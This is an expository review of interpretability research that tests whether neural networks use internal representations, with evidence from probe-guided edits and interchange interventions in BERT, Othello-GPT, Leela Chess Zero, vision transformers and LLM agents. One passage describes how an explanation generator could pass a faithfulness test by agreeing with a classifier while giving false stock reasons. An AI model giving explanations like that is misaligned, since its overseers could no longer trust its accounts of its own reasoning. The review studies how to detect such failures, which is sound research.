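The third assumption has a consequence for two heads. If both heads in the Cahul example read only one number, no vector makes them output "no" and 28,763 together, so no map can make that network follow the separate algorithm. But real heads read vectors with hundreds of dimensions, and two linear heads can output any pair of values unless their weights are parallel. An unrestricted map could then probably match the same network to both algorithms, so the comparison wouldn't show which one the network follows.

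### Which maps should count?

The usual reply is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps where there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant information linearly. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because of this result. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which is what a useful measure should do. However, Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

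Philosophers faced the same problem before neural networks made it a practical one. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best approached through generalization and prediction. The failure on new names supports their view, because a lookup table for the training names has no entries for new ones.

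Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a linear map whose swaps would make a language model use a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman", which no competent model should do. They found one in a model that handles English agreement correctly.

A simplified version with two numbers shows how. Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let k be −1 for a singular verb and +1 for a plural one. The verb depends only on k, which is −1 in every prompt because all the subjects are singular. A linear map that isn't a rotation can read the difference between two inputs along one direction and write it along another:

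h′ = h_b + (c·h_s − c·h_b) d, where c·d = 1.

Suppose h = (g, k), and the swap reads along c = (1, 1) and writes along d = (0, 1). If the base is about a man and the source about a woman, c·h rises by 2, and the swap adds all of this to k. This makes the verb plural, although the model never used gender to choose it. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so swapping along (1, 1)/√2 moves k only from −1 to 0, halfway to the plural. In the experiments, too, rotations had a weaker effect than maps that also stretch two of the dimensions. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

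In a two-head test, the swap could make unrelated heads appear to share information. If only the guiding head reads g and only the measured head reads k, the swap would still change the measured head's output according to g.

Such a map can also produce a plausible false result. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, so it may compute whether to carry a 1. A linear map found a subspace where swaps changed the answers as if they had changed the carry, for example from 91 to 81 for 27 + 64. Yet removing this subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the researchers' second check also suggested that the result was false. The direction that separated carry from no-carry inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the two directions lined up for real subject-verb agreement.

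Both checks also work with two heads. An experimenter can also run the same search on a network with random weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this and found that DAS could manipulate the network's answers once its hidden layer was much larger than its input. If the search succeeds as often with random weights as with the trained encoder, success with the trained encoder is not evidence that the heads share anything.

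## What have tests on other networks with two trained heads shown?

Some experiments on other networks with two trained heads remove part of the shared representation, some estimate how strongly each head depends on it, and some edit it but measure only one head. Few swap in a value and predict both heads' answers.

### Removing a covariate in a medical network

Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to older patients. Comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't would mix up the drug's effect with the effect of age. Statisticians can correct for this by predicting two things about each patient: how the patient would fare with and without the drug, and how likely the patient was to get it.

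Conan (2025), in *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, trained a network with two parallel heads on synthetic data. Nine shared layers turn ten patient characteristics into a shared representation, H. The outcome head computes Q(H, A), where A is 1 for patients who get the treatment and 0 for the rest. The treatment head computes g(H), the probability that A is 1.

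One characteristic, W₁, strongly affects both the treatment and the outcome. Conan trained a linear probe on each shared layer to predict W₁. The first layer's probe explained 95% of the variation in W₁, and the last layer's explained 69%. Conan then ranked each layer's neurons by the size of their weights in the probe and set the top 10% to zero. For comparison, Conan also zeroed the bottom 10% and a random 10%.

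The plan was to measure how much each head's error rose, but the results section reports only the estimated treatment effect, which combines the two heads' predictions. Zeroing the top neurons changed this estimate significantly in every layer, and zeroing the other neurons changed it much less.

At first sight, a combined estimate is useless for a question about two heads, because a change in it could come from either. But the way it combines them makes it more informative than that. Write Y for the patient's actual outcome, and Q(1) and Q(0) for the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. In simple cases, Conan's estimator gives the same result as the average over patients of

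Q(1) − Q(0) + A(Y − Q(1))/g − (1 − A)(Y − Q(0))/(1 − g).

The last two terms use the treatment head to correct the outcome head's errors. Suppose W₁ is +1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half, and doctors treat 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. The outcome is Y = 2A + 3W₁, so the true treatment effect is 2. If the outcome head loses W₁ and uses its average value, 0, for every patient, it predicts 2A. If the treatment head loses W₁, it predicts a 50% chance of treatment for everyone.

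| Heads that lose W₁ | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Outcome head only | 2 |
| Treatment head only | 2 |
| Both | 5 |

The estimate changes only if both heads lose W₁. This property is called double robustness, and it means that the change after Conan's edit suggests damage to both heads. This isn't proof, because a trained network's predictions are only approximately right even before an edit. If the treatment head is slightly off, it can't fully correct the outcome head, so damage to the outcome head alone will change the estimate a little. Each head's error, measured separately, would be much better evidence.

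Even if both errors rose, removing the neurons would show only that both heads depend on them. A neuron with a large weight in the probe for W₁ may also encode other characteristics, and the heads may depend on those instead. A head whose error didn't rise could still be using W₁, because the remaining 90% of the neurons may also encode it. Because the neurons were chosen with a probe, the experiment also doesn't show whether the neurons that matter most to one head matter to the other.

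A swap would allow much more specific predictions. In the example, replacing the part of H that encodes W₁ in a patient with W₁ = +1 with the same part from a patient with W₁ = −1 should lower the predicted outcome by 6 and the predicted chance of treatment from 75% to 25%. Random damage would be very unlikely to produce both changes.

### Classification and explanation in vision transformers

In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that also mark which parts of an image support their answer. The smaller of their two models cuts each image into 49 patches and computes one vector for each patch and one for the whole image.

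The model uses one linear output head to turn the whole-image vector into class scores and each patch vector into that patch's contribution to each class. Neither output feeds into the other, so the same question about shared use arises as with parallel heads. A version with separate heads for classification and explanation performed slightly worse.

To find out whether the two outputs rely on the same computation, the researchers looked at the attention heads inside the model, which move information between patches. For an attention head whose output is z, they calculated the average of

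|z · ∇L|,

where ∇L is the gradient of a loss L with respect to z. This estimates how much the loss would change if z were zero, without actually removing anything. They did this once with the classification loss and once with the explanation loss, and then correlated the two sets of scores across all the attention heads.

The correlation averaged 0.49 in the smaller model, ranging from 0.22 to 0.75 across ten sets of images. In a larger model it averaged 0.90. The larger model learned its explanations from a method that uses the gradients of the class scores, which may account for part of the difference. In the smaller model, the correlation within a single layer was at least 0.90 in each of the first six layers and fell to 0.43 in the last.

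Yoshikawa and colleagues conclude that classification and explanation share most of their computation until the final layers. But they found about the same overlap in models trained only to classify. In the smaller model, it was 0.54, compared with 0.49 after explanation training. On a nearly identical collection of images, the patch rankings that classification-only models gave as explanations had a correlation of −0.15 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.24 for models trained to explain. So a high overlap doesn't indicate that a model's explanations are good.

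Another weakness of this measure is that it can count an attention head as important for both outputs even if no number the head produces affects both. After the last layer's attention heads, nothing moves information between the vectors, so what a head in that layer adds to the whole-image vector can affect only the class scores, and what it adds to a patch vector can affect only the explanation. The correlation in this layer is still 0.43 because the score averages over all the vectors.

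In earlier layers, an attention head's output could affect both losses while carrying separate information for each in different directions of the same vector. The absolute value in the formula also discards the sign of each effect, so an overlap score doesn't show whether an edit changes the class and the explanation consistently or makes them contradict each other.

Another test in the same paper does use one output to make a prediction about the other. The researchers covered image patches in the order of importance given by the model's own explanation and measured how the probability of the predicted class changed. They compared this order with one from SHAP, which estimates each patch's importance by running the model on many partly covered copies of the image. Across four measures on each of ten sets of images, the model's own explanation did at least as well as SHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons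 and beat a random order in all 40.

This is good evidence that the explanation picks out patches that matter to the classification. But the edit is to the image, so it doesn't show whether both outputs use the same part of H or separate copies of the patch's content.

There is also some evidence that one output can improve a lot without much effect on the other. Yoshikawa and colleagues gave classifiers the ability to explain by adding a fixed vector to their weights, without further training. The explanations' correlation with the correct ranking of patches rose from −0.15 to 0.20, while classification accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 91.1%. Individual predictions may still have changed, however, and editing weights is different from editing H.

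### Leela's policy and value heads

Researchers have edited the internal vectors of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, in several ways, but the main results concern its policy head. The network seems ideal for a two-head test because its policy and value heads share these vectors, one for each of the 64 squares. The policy head turns them into a probability for every legal move, and the value head turns them into the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

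Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network considers future moves. They took puzzles with a single winning move and made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding a pawn, so that this move no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its vector for one square with the vector from the altered position.

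The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its vector in a middle layer lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. Replacing the vector of the most influential other square in each position, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

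Jenner and colleagues used the value head only to select suitable altered positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiment to moves further ahead, again measuring the log odds of the correct move.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, came closer to a two-head test. They studied puzzles in which the policy head chooses the winning move when applied to an intermediate layer, but a different move when applied to the final layer. They suspected that the last layers favor safe moves too strongly. To test this, they calculated the direction in the shared vectors that makes the policy head favor moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and shifted the vectors in the opposite direction.

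Pushing at a layer near the end raised the share of ordinary puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than random directions produced. It also recovered 71.7% of a separate set of these "forgotten" puzzles. The policy head both guided the edit and was used to measure its effect, so the experiment shows that the edit changed the policy but not whether it changed anything the value head uses.

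Sandmann and colleagues studied the value head only on unedited positions. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player a higher winning probability after the correct move than after the policy head's move. This doesn't show that the heads disagree, because the value head was evaluating the positions after each move, while the policy head's output was based on the position before. On that earlier position, the value head's output didn't reflect the win either, with an average winning probability of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for puzzles the network solves.

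None of these results shows how both heads respond to the same edit. Sandmann and colleagues' data do allow a prediction, though. In a well-trained network, the value of a position should roughly equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the policy head is to choose each move. On the forgotten puzzles, the policy head gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and the value head gives a winning probability of 75.7% after it. The other moves lead to a winning probability of about 12% on average. Together, these come to

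0.169 × 75.7% + 0.831 × 12.3% ≈ 23%,

close to the value head's actual 21.6%.

Suppose pushing the shared vectors raises the probability of the correct move to 60%. If the value head responds consistently, its winning probability for the unplayed position should rise to

0.60 × 75.7% + 0.40 × 12.3% ≈ 50%.

A rise to about 50% would be good evidence that both heads depend on the edited direction, if random edits of the same size don't have a similar effect. If the figure stays near 22%, the edit probably changed something that only the policy head uses.

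### Training a network to pass the test

So far, the experiments have looked for dependence in networks that nobody trained to have it. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds it deliberately. The experimenter chooses an algorithm that the network should follow, performs swaps during training, and penalizes the network when the result differs from the algorithm's prediction. In general form, the loss is

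L = L_task + λ E[d(ỹ, y*)],

where ỹ is the network's output after a swap and y* is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The function d measures the difference, E is the average over swaps, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Unlike distributed alignment search, which looks for a place where swaps already work, this training changes the network's weights until they do.

Conan describes a special case in which the network should ignore certain characteristics. The base and source inputs differ only in those characteristics, so a swap should leave the output unchanged, and y* is the network's original output. If the swap replaces an entire layer, and nothing else from the base reaches the later layers, those layers receive exactly what they would receive from the source. The penalty then only requires the network to give the same answer to both inputs, which ordinary training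 could achieve without a swap. To control where the network stores something, the experimenter has to swap only part of a layer.

For two heads, the loss can include a penalty for each. In the Cahul example, the experimenter copies a part u of H from a passage with a population of 18,763 into one with 28,763. If the size head's target is "no" and the number head's target is 18,763, training pushes both heads to depend on u. If the number head's target is 28,763 instead, training pushes that head to use something other than u.

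If the network then passes the same test on new passages, the result is good evidence of shared use in that network, even though training produced the dependence. But it is no evidence of whether the heads shared u before this training, or whether they would share it in a network that never had this training.

### Does passing make an explanation faithful?

Explanations are a harder case. Here the classifier usually exists already, and the aim is to train something else to explain its decisions without changing them. Conan describes causal proxy models, which learn to imitate a classifier both on ordinary inputs and on inputs with some property changed:

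L = L_factual + λ L_counterfactual.

A method called CAuSE (2025) uses interchange intervention training to tie an explanation generator to a classifier. The first term of the training loss penalizes differences from the classifier's ordinary outputs, and the second penalizes differences in how the outputs change.

The meaning of success depends on what the training compares. Suppose the size head is the classifier, and a generator writes a sentence explaining its answer. After each swap in H, training checks whether the sentence supports the size head's new answer. The generator could pass by working out the answer from H and adding a stock reason. For Cahul, it might write "Cahul is large because it has a railway station" and then, when a swap lowers the population to 18,763 and the size head switches to "no", write "Cahul is small because it has no railway station."

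The generator would agree with the classifier after every swap, including swaps it never saw in training. Its explanation would still be false, because the size head uses the population and ignores the station. A perfect score would show that the generator follows the classifier's decisions, but not that it gives the real reasons for them.

To test the reasons an explanation gives, the experimenter has to edit what it mentions and measure the classifier's output. If the explanation mentions a railway station, the experimenter changes the part of H that encodes the station, leaves the population alone, and reruns the size head. The output stays "yes", so the explanation fails. If the explanation mentions the population, the experimenter changes 28,763 to 18,763 in H, and the output changes to "no", as it should.

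Developers could train the generator on this test too. That would be less of a problem because the classifier's weights stay fixed, so the generator can't change how the classifier responds. If each edit changes only the property that the explanation mentions, the generator can pass only by mentioning properties the classifier uses.

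## Do a model's own predictions follow an edit made through a probe?

Researchers can run the same kind of test on a network with only one output head. They train a probe on its internal vectors, use the probe as the guiding head, and measure the network's own prediction. In the first of the main experiments, in 2020, researchers could predict only that the model would get worse, but by the last, in 2023, they could predict which answers it would give.

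### Removing a property

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues removed a property from BERT's vectors and compared the drop in word-prediction accuracy with the drop from removing random directions. As a second control, they put the property back by attaching the correct labels to the edited vectors, retrained the final step, and checked whether accuracy recovered.

Removing part-of-speech information (45 categories) cut accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing random directions cut it to 56%. Restoring the part-of-speech labels brought accuracy back to 93%. For grammatical relations, restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 74%, so that edit had evidently removed other information too.

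In a version of the experiment that hid the word BERT had to predict, removing information about broader parts of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often predicted a noun or a verb where a small grammatical word belonged.

The replacement words make sense afterwards, but nobody could have predicted them from the edit. Removing a property takes away a reason for the right answer without giving a reason for any other. If an edit changes a digit in Cahul's population, you can calculate the new total, but if it erases the population, you can predict only that the total will probably be wrong. Damage to the representation would have the same effect, so the test is whether accuracy drops more than it does with the control.

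This comparison turned out to be fragile. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties and also tried mean projection. This method removes only one direction per category, the difference between that category's average vector and the average for all the others. Accuracy before any edit was 94.1%.

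| Property | Method | Projections | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | Original | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relations | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | Original | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed parts of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | Original | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
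| Broad parts of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. Taken at face value, this gives no evidence that BERT uses those two properties, but the control was probably too harsh. Random directions are practically always independent, so 779 of them cover all 768 dimensions, and removing them leaves nothing of the vector. The classifiers' directions must have overlapped much more. In the version with hidden words, 738 projections removed only 425 independent dimensions.

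Mean projection avoids this problem, because removing 41 random directions hardly affects BERT. Removing grammatical relations this way lowered BERT's performance by 14.5 points more than the control did. With a third method, LEACE, the difference was about 7 points. Elazar and colleagues were probably right that BERT's final layer uses grammatical relations.

### Two readings of the same sentence

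Tucker and colleagues could predict more because they edited BERT's vectors towards particular readings of an ambiguous sentence, making one edit towards each reading from the same starting vectors. The two edits should have similar effects if they merely disturb BERT, but different effects if BERT uses the structure that the probe reads. In the second case, researchers can use grammar to predict which effect each edit should have.

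One set had 243 sentences like "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", which allows "was" or "were". Another had 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". If the dog scratched the vet, the blank needs a subject, such as "she". If the vet ran, the blank can take an adverb, such as "immediately".

The researchers used a depth probe, which estimates how far down each word sits in the tree diagram of a sentence, and a distance probe, which estimates how many steps apart two words are in that tree. They trained linear, two-layer and three-layer versions of the distance probe.

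Edits towards the plural reading through the three-layer distance probe made plural verbs significantly more likely in some of the 25 layers tested, including layers 6 to 14. In layers 4 to 21, plural verbs were more likely after the plural edit than after the singular one. The sentences with adverbs gave a similar result in layers 5 to 19. Edits through the linear distance probe had weaker effects. Edits through the depth probe had no consistent effect, although the probe could read depth well.

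Tucker and colleagues conclude that BERT uses something like distances rather than depths. It's also possible that the depth probe was a poor guide for the edits. A ten-word sentence has ten depths but 45 distances between pairs of words, so an edit that gets all the depths right may leave much of the sentence's structure undetermined.

The success of the three-layer probe counts against the common advice to keep probes simple. The reason for that advice is that a complex probe may learn to infer the grammar from features that BERT doesn't use for grammar. But editing such features would be unlikely to change the verb in the right direction.

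The second model was a version of BERT trained further to answer questions by marking a stretch of text, as Geva and colleagues' span head does. In a typical example, "smart women and rich men who were desperate" bribed a judge, and the model had to say who was desperate. The answer is both groups or only the rich men, depending on whom "who were desperate" describes. There were 192 questions of this kind and 144 about sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope."

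In this model, the probes detected sentence structure well, and after an edit they detected the intended structure, but the model's answers didn't change to match. The answers depended more on which layer was edited than on which interpretation of the sentence the edit favored. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use the structure its probes detect, but say they can't prove it. The same method had worked on the first model, which makes this failure more informative.

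### Why the direction of change matters

Ravfogel and colleagues used a method called AlterRep to change whether BERT encodes a blank as inside or outside a relative clause, and they predicted the effects from English grammar. In "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", encoding the blank as inside the clause should favour the wrong verb, "are", and encoding it as outside should favour "is". In "The skater that the officer loves ___ happy", both nouns are singular, so neither edit should affect the choice of verb.

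The error is the probability of the wrong verb, counting only "is" and "are". For sentences with one singular and one plural noun, it was about 8% before any edit. The table shows what should happen if an edit just damages the vector and pushes BERT's choice towards 50–50, what should happen if BERT uses the clause boundary, and what happened in BERT-base, a version with 12 layers.

| Sentences | Blank encoded as | If BERT uses the boundary | If the edit only does damage | Result |
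|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns differ in number | Inside | Error rises | Error rises | Up by as much as 14 points |
| Nouns differ in number | Outside | Error falls | Error rises | Down by at most 2 points |
| Nouns differ, and BERT preferred the wrong verb | Outside | Error falls | Error falls | Down by as much as 16 points |
| Nouns have the same number | Either | No change | Error rises | No significant change |

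The two largest effects are the least useful for ruling out damage, because damage would produce them too. The 2-point fall is in the expected direction, but the error bars before and after the edit overlap. The last row is the best evidence, because an edit that generally disrupted BERT's choice of verb should have caused errors in those sentences as well, and this edit didn't.

So a correctly predicted direction is stronger evidence than a change alone, but only where damage would have caused the opposite change or where the researchers also predict no change. A drop in accuracy after removal is like the table's first row on its own. As a further check, the researchers made edits in ten random subspaces, each with the same number of dimensions. These caused only very small changes, which didn't match any of the predictions.

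Ravfogel and colleagues also predicted that the edit might carry over between types of relative clause. They learned the directions from one type, such as "that the employee welcomed", and tested them on others, such as "that was welcomed by the employee". The errors changed in the same way, but less. BERT seems to encode clause boundaries partly in a general form and partly in one specific to each type.

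Probes could read the boundary from every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, 5 to 8. In BERT-large, the effective layers were 12 to 17 of 24. Some layers in three smaller versions also fitted the prediction. Encoding the blank as inside the clause raised the error, encoding it as outside didn't, and the change was larger than with random edits. In the smallest version, which has two layers, neither layer fitted the prediction. The failures are harder to interpret than the successes, because a layer may use the boundary in a nonlinear way that AlterRep's linear classifiers miss.

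### Flipping a disc in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as "C5", with no board and no rules. Its most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, so the model wasn't just remembering games.

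They then trained a nonlinear probe to classify each square as empty, black or white. In the best layer, it misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, they edited its vectors until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then looked at which moves the model predicted.

Li and colleagues repeated the edit in each later layer because, in one example, the layer after the first edit partly restored the disc's original colour. That layer still had access to unedited information about earlier moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a 2025 paper on how to define a "world model", notes that editing just one layer also helped, though less. Starting only in the deepest layers worked poorly, even though the probe's output changed to the new colour. Li and colleagues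 think too few layers remained for the model to work out the new legal moves.

To score an edit, they took the model's N most likely moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board. Each illegal move on this list and each legal move missing from it counted as an error. Without the edit, the model's predictions fitted the original board and averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited one. With the edit, they averaged 0.12. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so a board with any errors has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the list was entirely correct for at least 94% of the boards.

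A second set contained 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. On these boards, the edit cut the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the legal moves for such boards, so it must have somehow derived them from the edited vectors.

This is a much stricter test than checking only for a drop in accuracy. Flipping a disc can make some moves illegal and others legal. Damage might easily make the model miss legal moves, but it would rarely make the model predict exactly the newly legal ones.

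### From black and white to mine and yours

Linear probes did badly in these first experiments, with an error rate of at least 20% in every layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the problem was the labels. The model tracks which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, more than which discs are black.

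To see why this matters, let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

c = p × m.

If the model's vector encodes m along one direction and p along another, a linear probe can read m directly. It can't read c, because no weighted sum of p and m gives their product. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe worked.

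Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of this accuracy a probe could reach without information about the board state. A linear probe for black and white did no better than a baseline that used only where players had placed discs, while one for mine and yours closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

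The edit became simpler too. Instead of searching for a suitable change by gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the vector in each layer:

h ← h + αw,

where w is the direction for, say, "this disc is mine". Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 for the nonlinear probe. When they erased a disc instead of flipping it, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear probe.

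The linear edit is better evidence about how the model encodes the board, even though the error rates for flipping are nearly equal. Gradient descent computes a new change for each board, and that change may work for reasons peculiar to that board. A linear probe gives one direction for each square and state in a layer, and the same direction has to work for every board.

A successful edit doesn't show that the model always works out its moves from the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. They suggest the model has simpler methods for late positions, when most squares are full. Yet board edits still worked on 1,000 late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The board evidently affects the moves there, but it may be only one of several influences.

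### Have the Othello results held up?

Researchers have repeated the linear edit several times. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested it on 1,000 new positions and got almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Edits made through a probe they built, which combines one vector for each square with one for each state of a square, worked about as well. However, they tried ten strengths for every edited square in each position, or 1,000 combinations for three squares. If they kept the best result each time, the edit had many more chances to succeed than one with a fixed strength.

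In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new models on pairs of games with different rules, then trained a separate probe for each game. In one variant, players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. A probe for standard Othello could guide edits in this variant almost as well as the variant's own probe, which suggests that the model uses much the same representation of the board for both games.

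It also suggests that the test isn't very sensitive to the exact direction of the edit. The directions for the two games had an average cosine of only about 0.67. The researchers edited all eight layers at once, with a strength they hadn't fully tuned, and they acknowledge this may have been more than necessary. A strong edit can work even when its direction is somewhat wrong.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) compares the representations of seven families of language models and finds support for the claim that models learn the board. Since this support doesn't come from edits, it is weaker evidence of whether the models use the board.

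The most serious challenge comes from *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), in which Brodjian, Hobley and Perona trained the same kind of model on standard Othello and on three simpler variants. Probes could read the board in all four models, but each simplification of the rules made edits through the probes less effective.

This is easy to explain for the variant without flipping. The standard rule for placing discs makes every game fill the same checkerboard, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. A probe can therefore get the colour right using only information about which squares are full, and the model doesn't need to track colour separately.

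Edits through the probes worked much less well in another variant, where players may place a disc next to any of their own. Trapped discs still flip, but only 0.27 per move on average instead of 2.2. The legal moves still depend on the colours of the discs, so the model must take colour into account somehow. It may work out legal moves from the sequence of earlier moves without first combining those moves into a board that an experimenter can edit.

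Brodjian and colleagues found a sharper contrast in Rayworld, an artificial world in which two discs move at constant speed and the model receives each moment as a row of up to 128 brightness values. Probes could read the discs' positions and velocities, but edits through those probes did not move the discs in the model's predicted next frame. The researchers then trained a map in the opposite direction, from positions and velocities to the model's internal vector. Overwriting the vector in one layer with this map's output did move the discs.

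The second result shows that specifying positions can control the model, but not that the model itself uses positions. Brodjian and colleagues' analysis suggests that the vector contains a partly finished image of the next frame, and that their map works by approximating this image. If so, the edit directly supplies much of the next frame.

Their findings also weaken the case that the question-answering version of BERT doesn't use sentence structure. Tucker and colleagues' probes could read sentence structure in that model too, but its predictions didn't follow edits made through them. The model may not use sentence structure, or may use it in a form that those edits didn't change.

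## Can one readout hold information that the other does not use?

A model can make a bad decision even when it contains the information needed for a good one. If a probe decodes the right answer from h on an input where the model's output is wrong, the model may not have used that information, or it may have used it but given more weight to something else.

Luo and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in language models that act as agents, choosing one action after another to reach a goal. They call it value-policy dissociation. The value of an action is how well things are expected to go after it, and the policy is how the model chooses actions.

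### Right values, wrong moves

They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In Grid, an agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but every prompt lists all the cells it has seen so far and whether each is free or blocked. A move has a higher value if it leaves fewer steps to the goal, counting unseen cells as free.

Suppose the agent is at [1,1], the goal is three cells up at [1,4], and the cell directly above the agent is blocked. Going left or right leaves a path of 4 steps, and going down leaves 6. The Manhattan distance, which counts rows and columns and ignores obstacles, is 4 after any of these moves. A linear probe on the vector at the prompt's last token predicted the values of all four moves. It did well even where an obstacle made the Manhattan distance misleading, so the vector contains more than the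 positions of the agent and the goal.

WebShop is a simulated online shop. The agent has up to 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits an instruction, and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The value of a click can't be calculated exactly, so the researchers let the model continue 40 times after each candidate click and averaged the rewards. A linear classifier then compared the vectors of two products listed in the prompt and predicted which had the higher average.

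The table shows how often the readout and the model's choice were right, as a percentage of the states tested.

| Environment | Model | Both right | Only readout right | Only choice right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen 7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid | GPT-OSS 20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid | Qwen 32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen 7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
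| WebShop | GPT-OSS 20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| WebShop | Qwen 32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

The difference between the two middle columns always equals the difference between the two accuracies, so the large imbalance means only that the readout is more accurate than the policy. The probe also had an advantage, because it learned from correct values on 1,200 maps while the model had only its instructions.

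A more informative test is whether the choice tends to be right when the readout is right. In WebShop, Qwen 7B picked the better product in 48% of the states where the readout was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. This would be expected if value had no influence on the choice. However, Luo and colleagues kept only states where repeated sampling from the model gave at least two different products. Value may determine the choice in clear cases, which this selection leaves out.

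In Grid, the readout is almost never wrong, so the same comparison provides little evidence. Some of the "wrong" moves may also reflect caution. According to the prompt, an unknown cell isn't necessarily free, so an agent might reasonably prefer a longer route through cells it has seen. But caution doesn't explain why Qwen 7B alternated between the same two actions on 81% of the maps.

Such gaps also appear without a probe. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoff a model gets with the payoff it could have got by acting optimally on its beliefs, and finds a gap even for beliefs the model states in words. This is good evidence that models make poor use of information they have, and it doesn't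 depend on finding the right direction in h. But a model that used its beliefs a little, and badly, would show the same gap.

### Natural Value Transport

If value influences the choice, raising a move's value inside h should make the model more likely to choose it. Luo and colleagues tried two ways of raising it. One uses the probe's direction. The other, Natural Value Transport, uses the regression described earlier, fitted in Grid to pairs of prompts that differ in one blocked cell. In WebShop, the pairs are products on the same page. If B is the fitted matrix and δv the requested change in value, the edit adds

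αBδv

to h, where α sets the strength.

The WebShop comparison is especially clean because the probe edit is the part of the transport edit that lies along the probe's direction, so both edits change that probe's output by the same amount. If the transport edit affects the choice more, the difference must come from directions the probe doesn't read.

Three control edits had the same length as the transport edit. One pointed along the probe's direction, one pointed in a random direction, and the third was a shuffled version of the transport. To shuffle it in Grid, the researchers matched each change in value with the change in h from a different pair before fitting B. In WebShop, they fitted B normally and then rearranged its entries.

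To measure the effect, they took the action a⁺ that the readout preferred and an alternative a⁻, and calculated

log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

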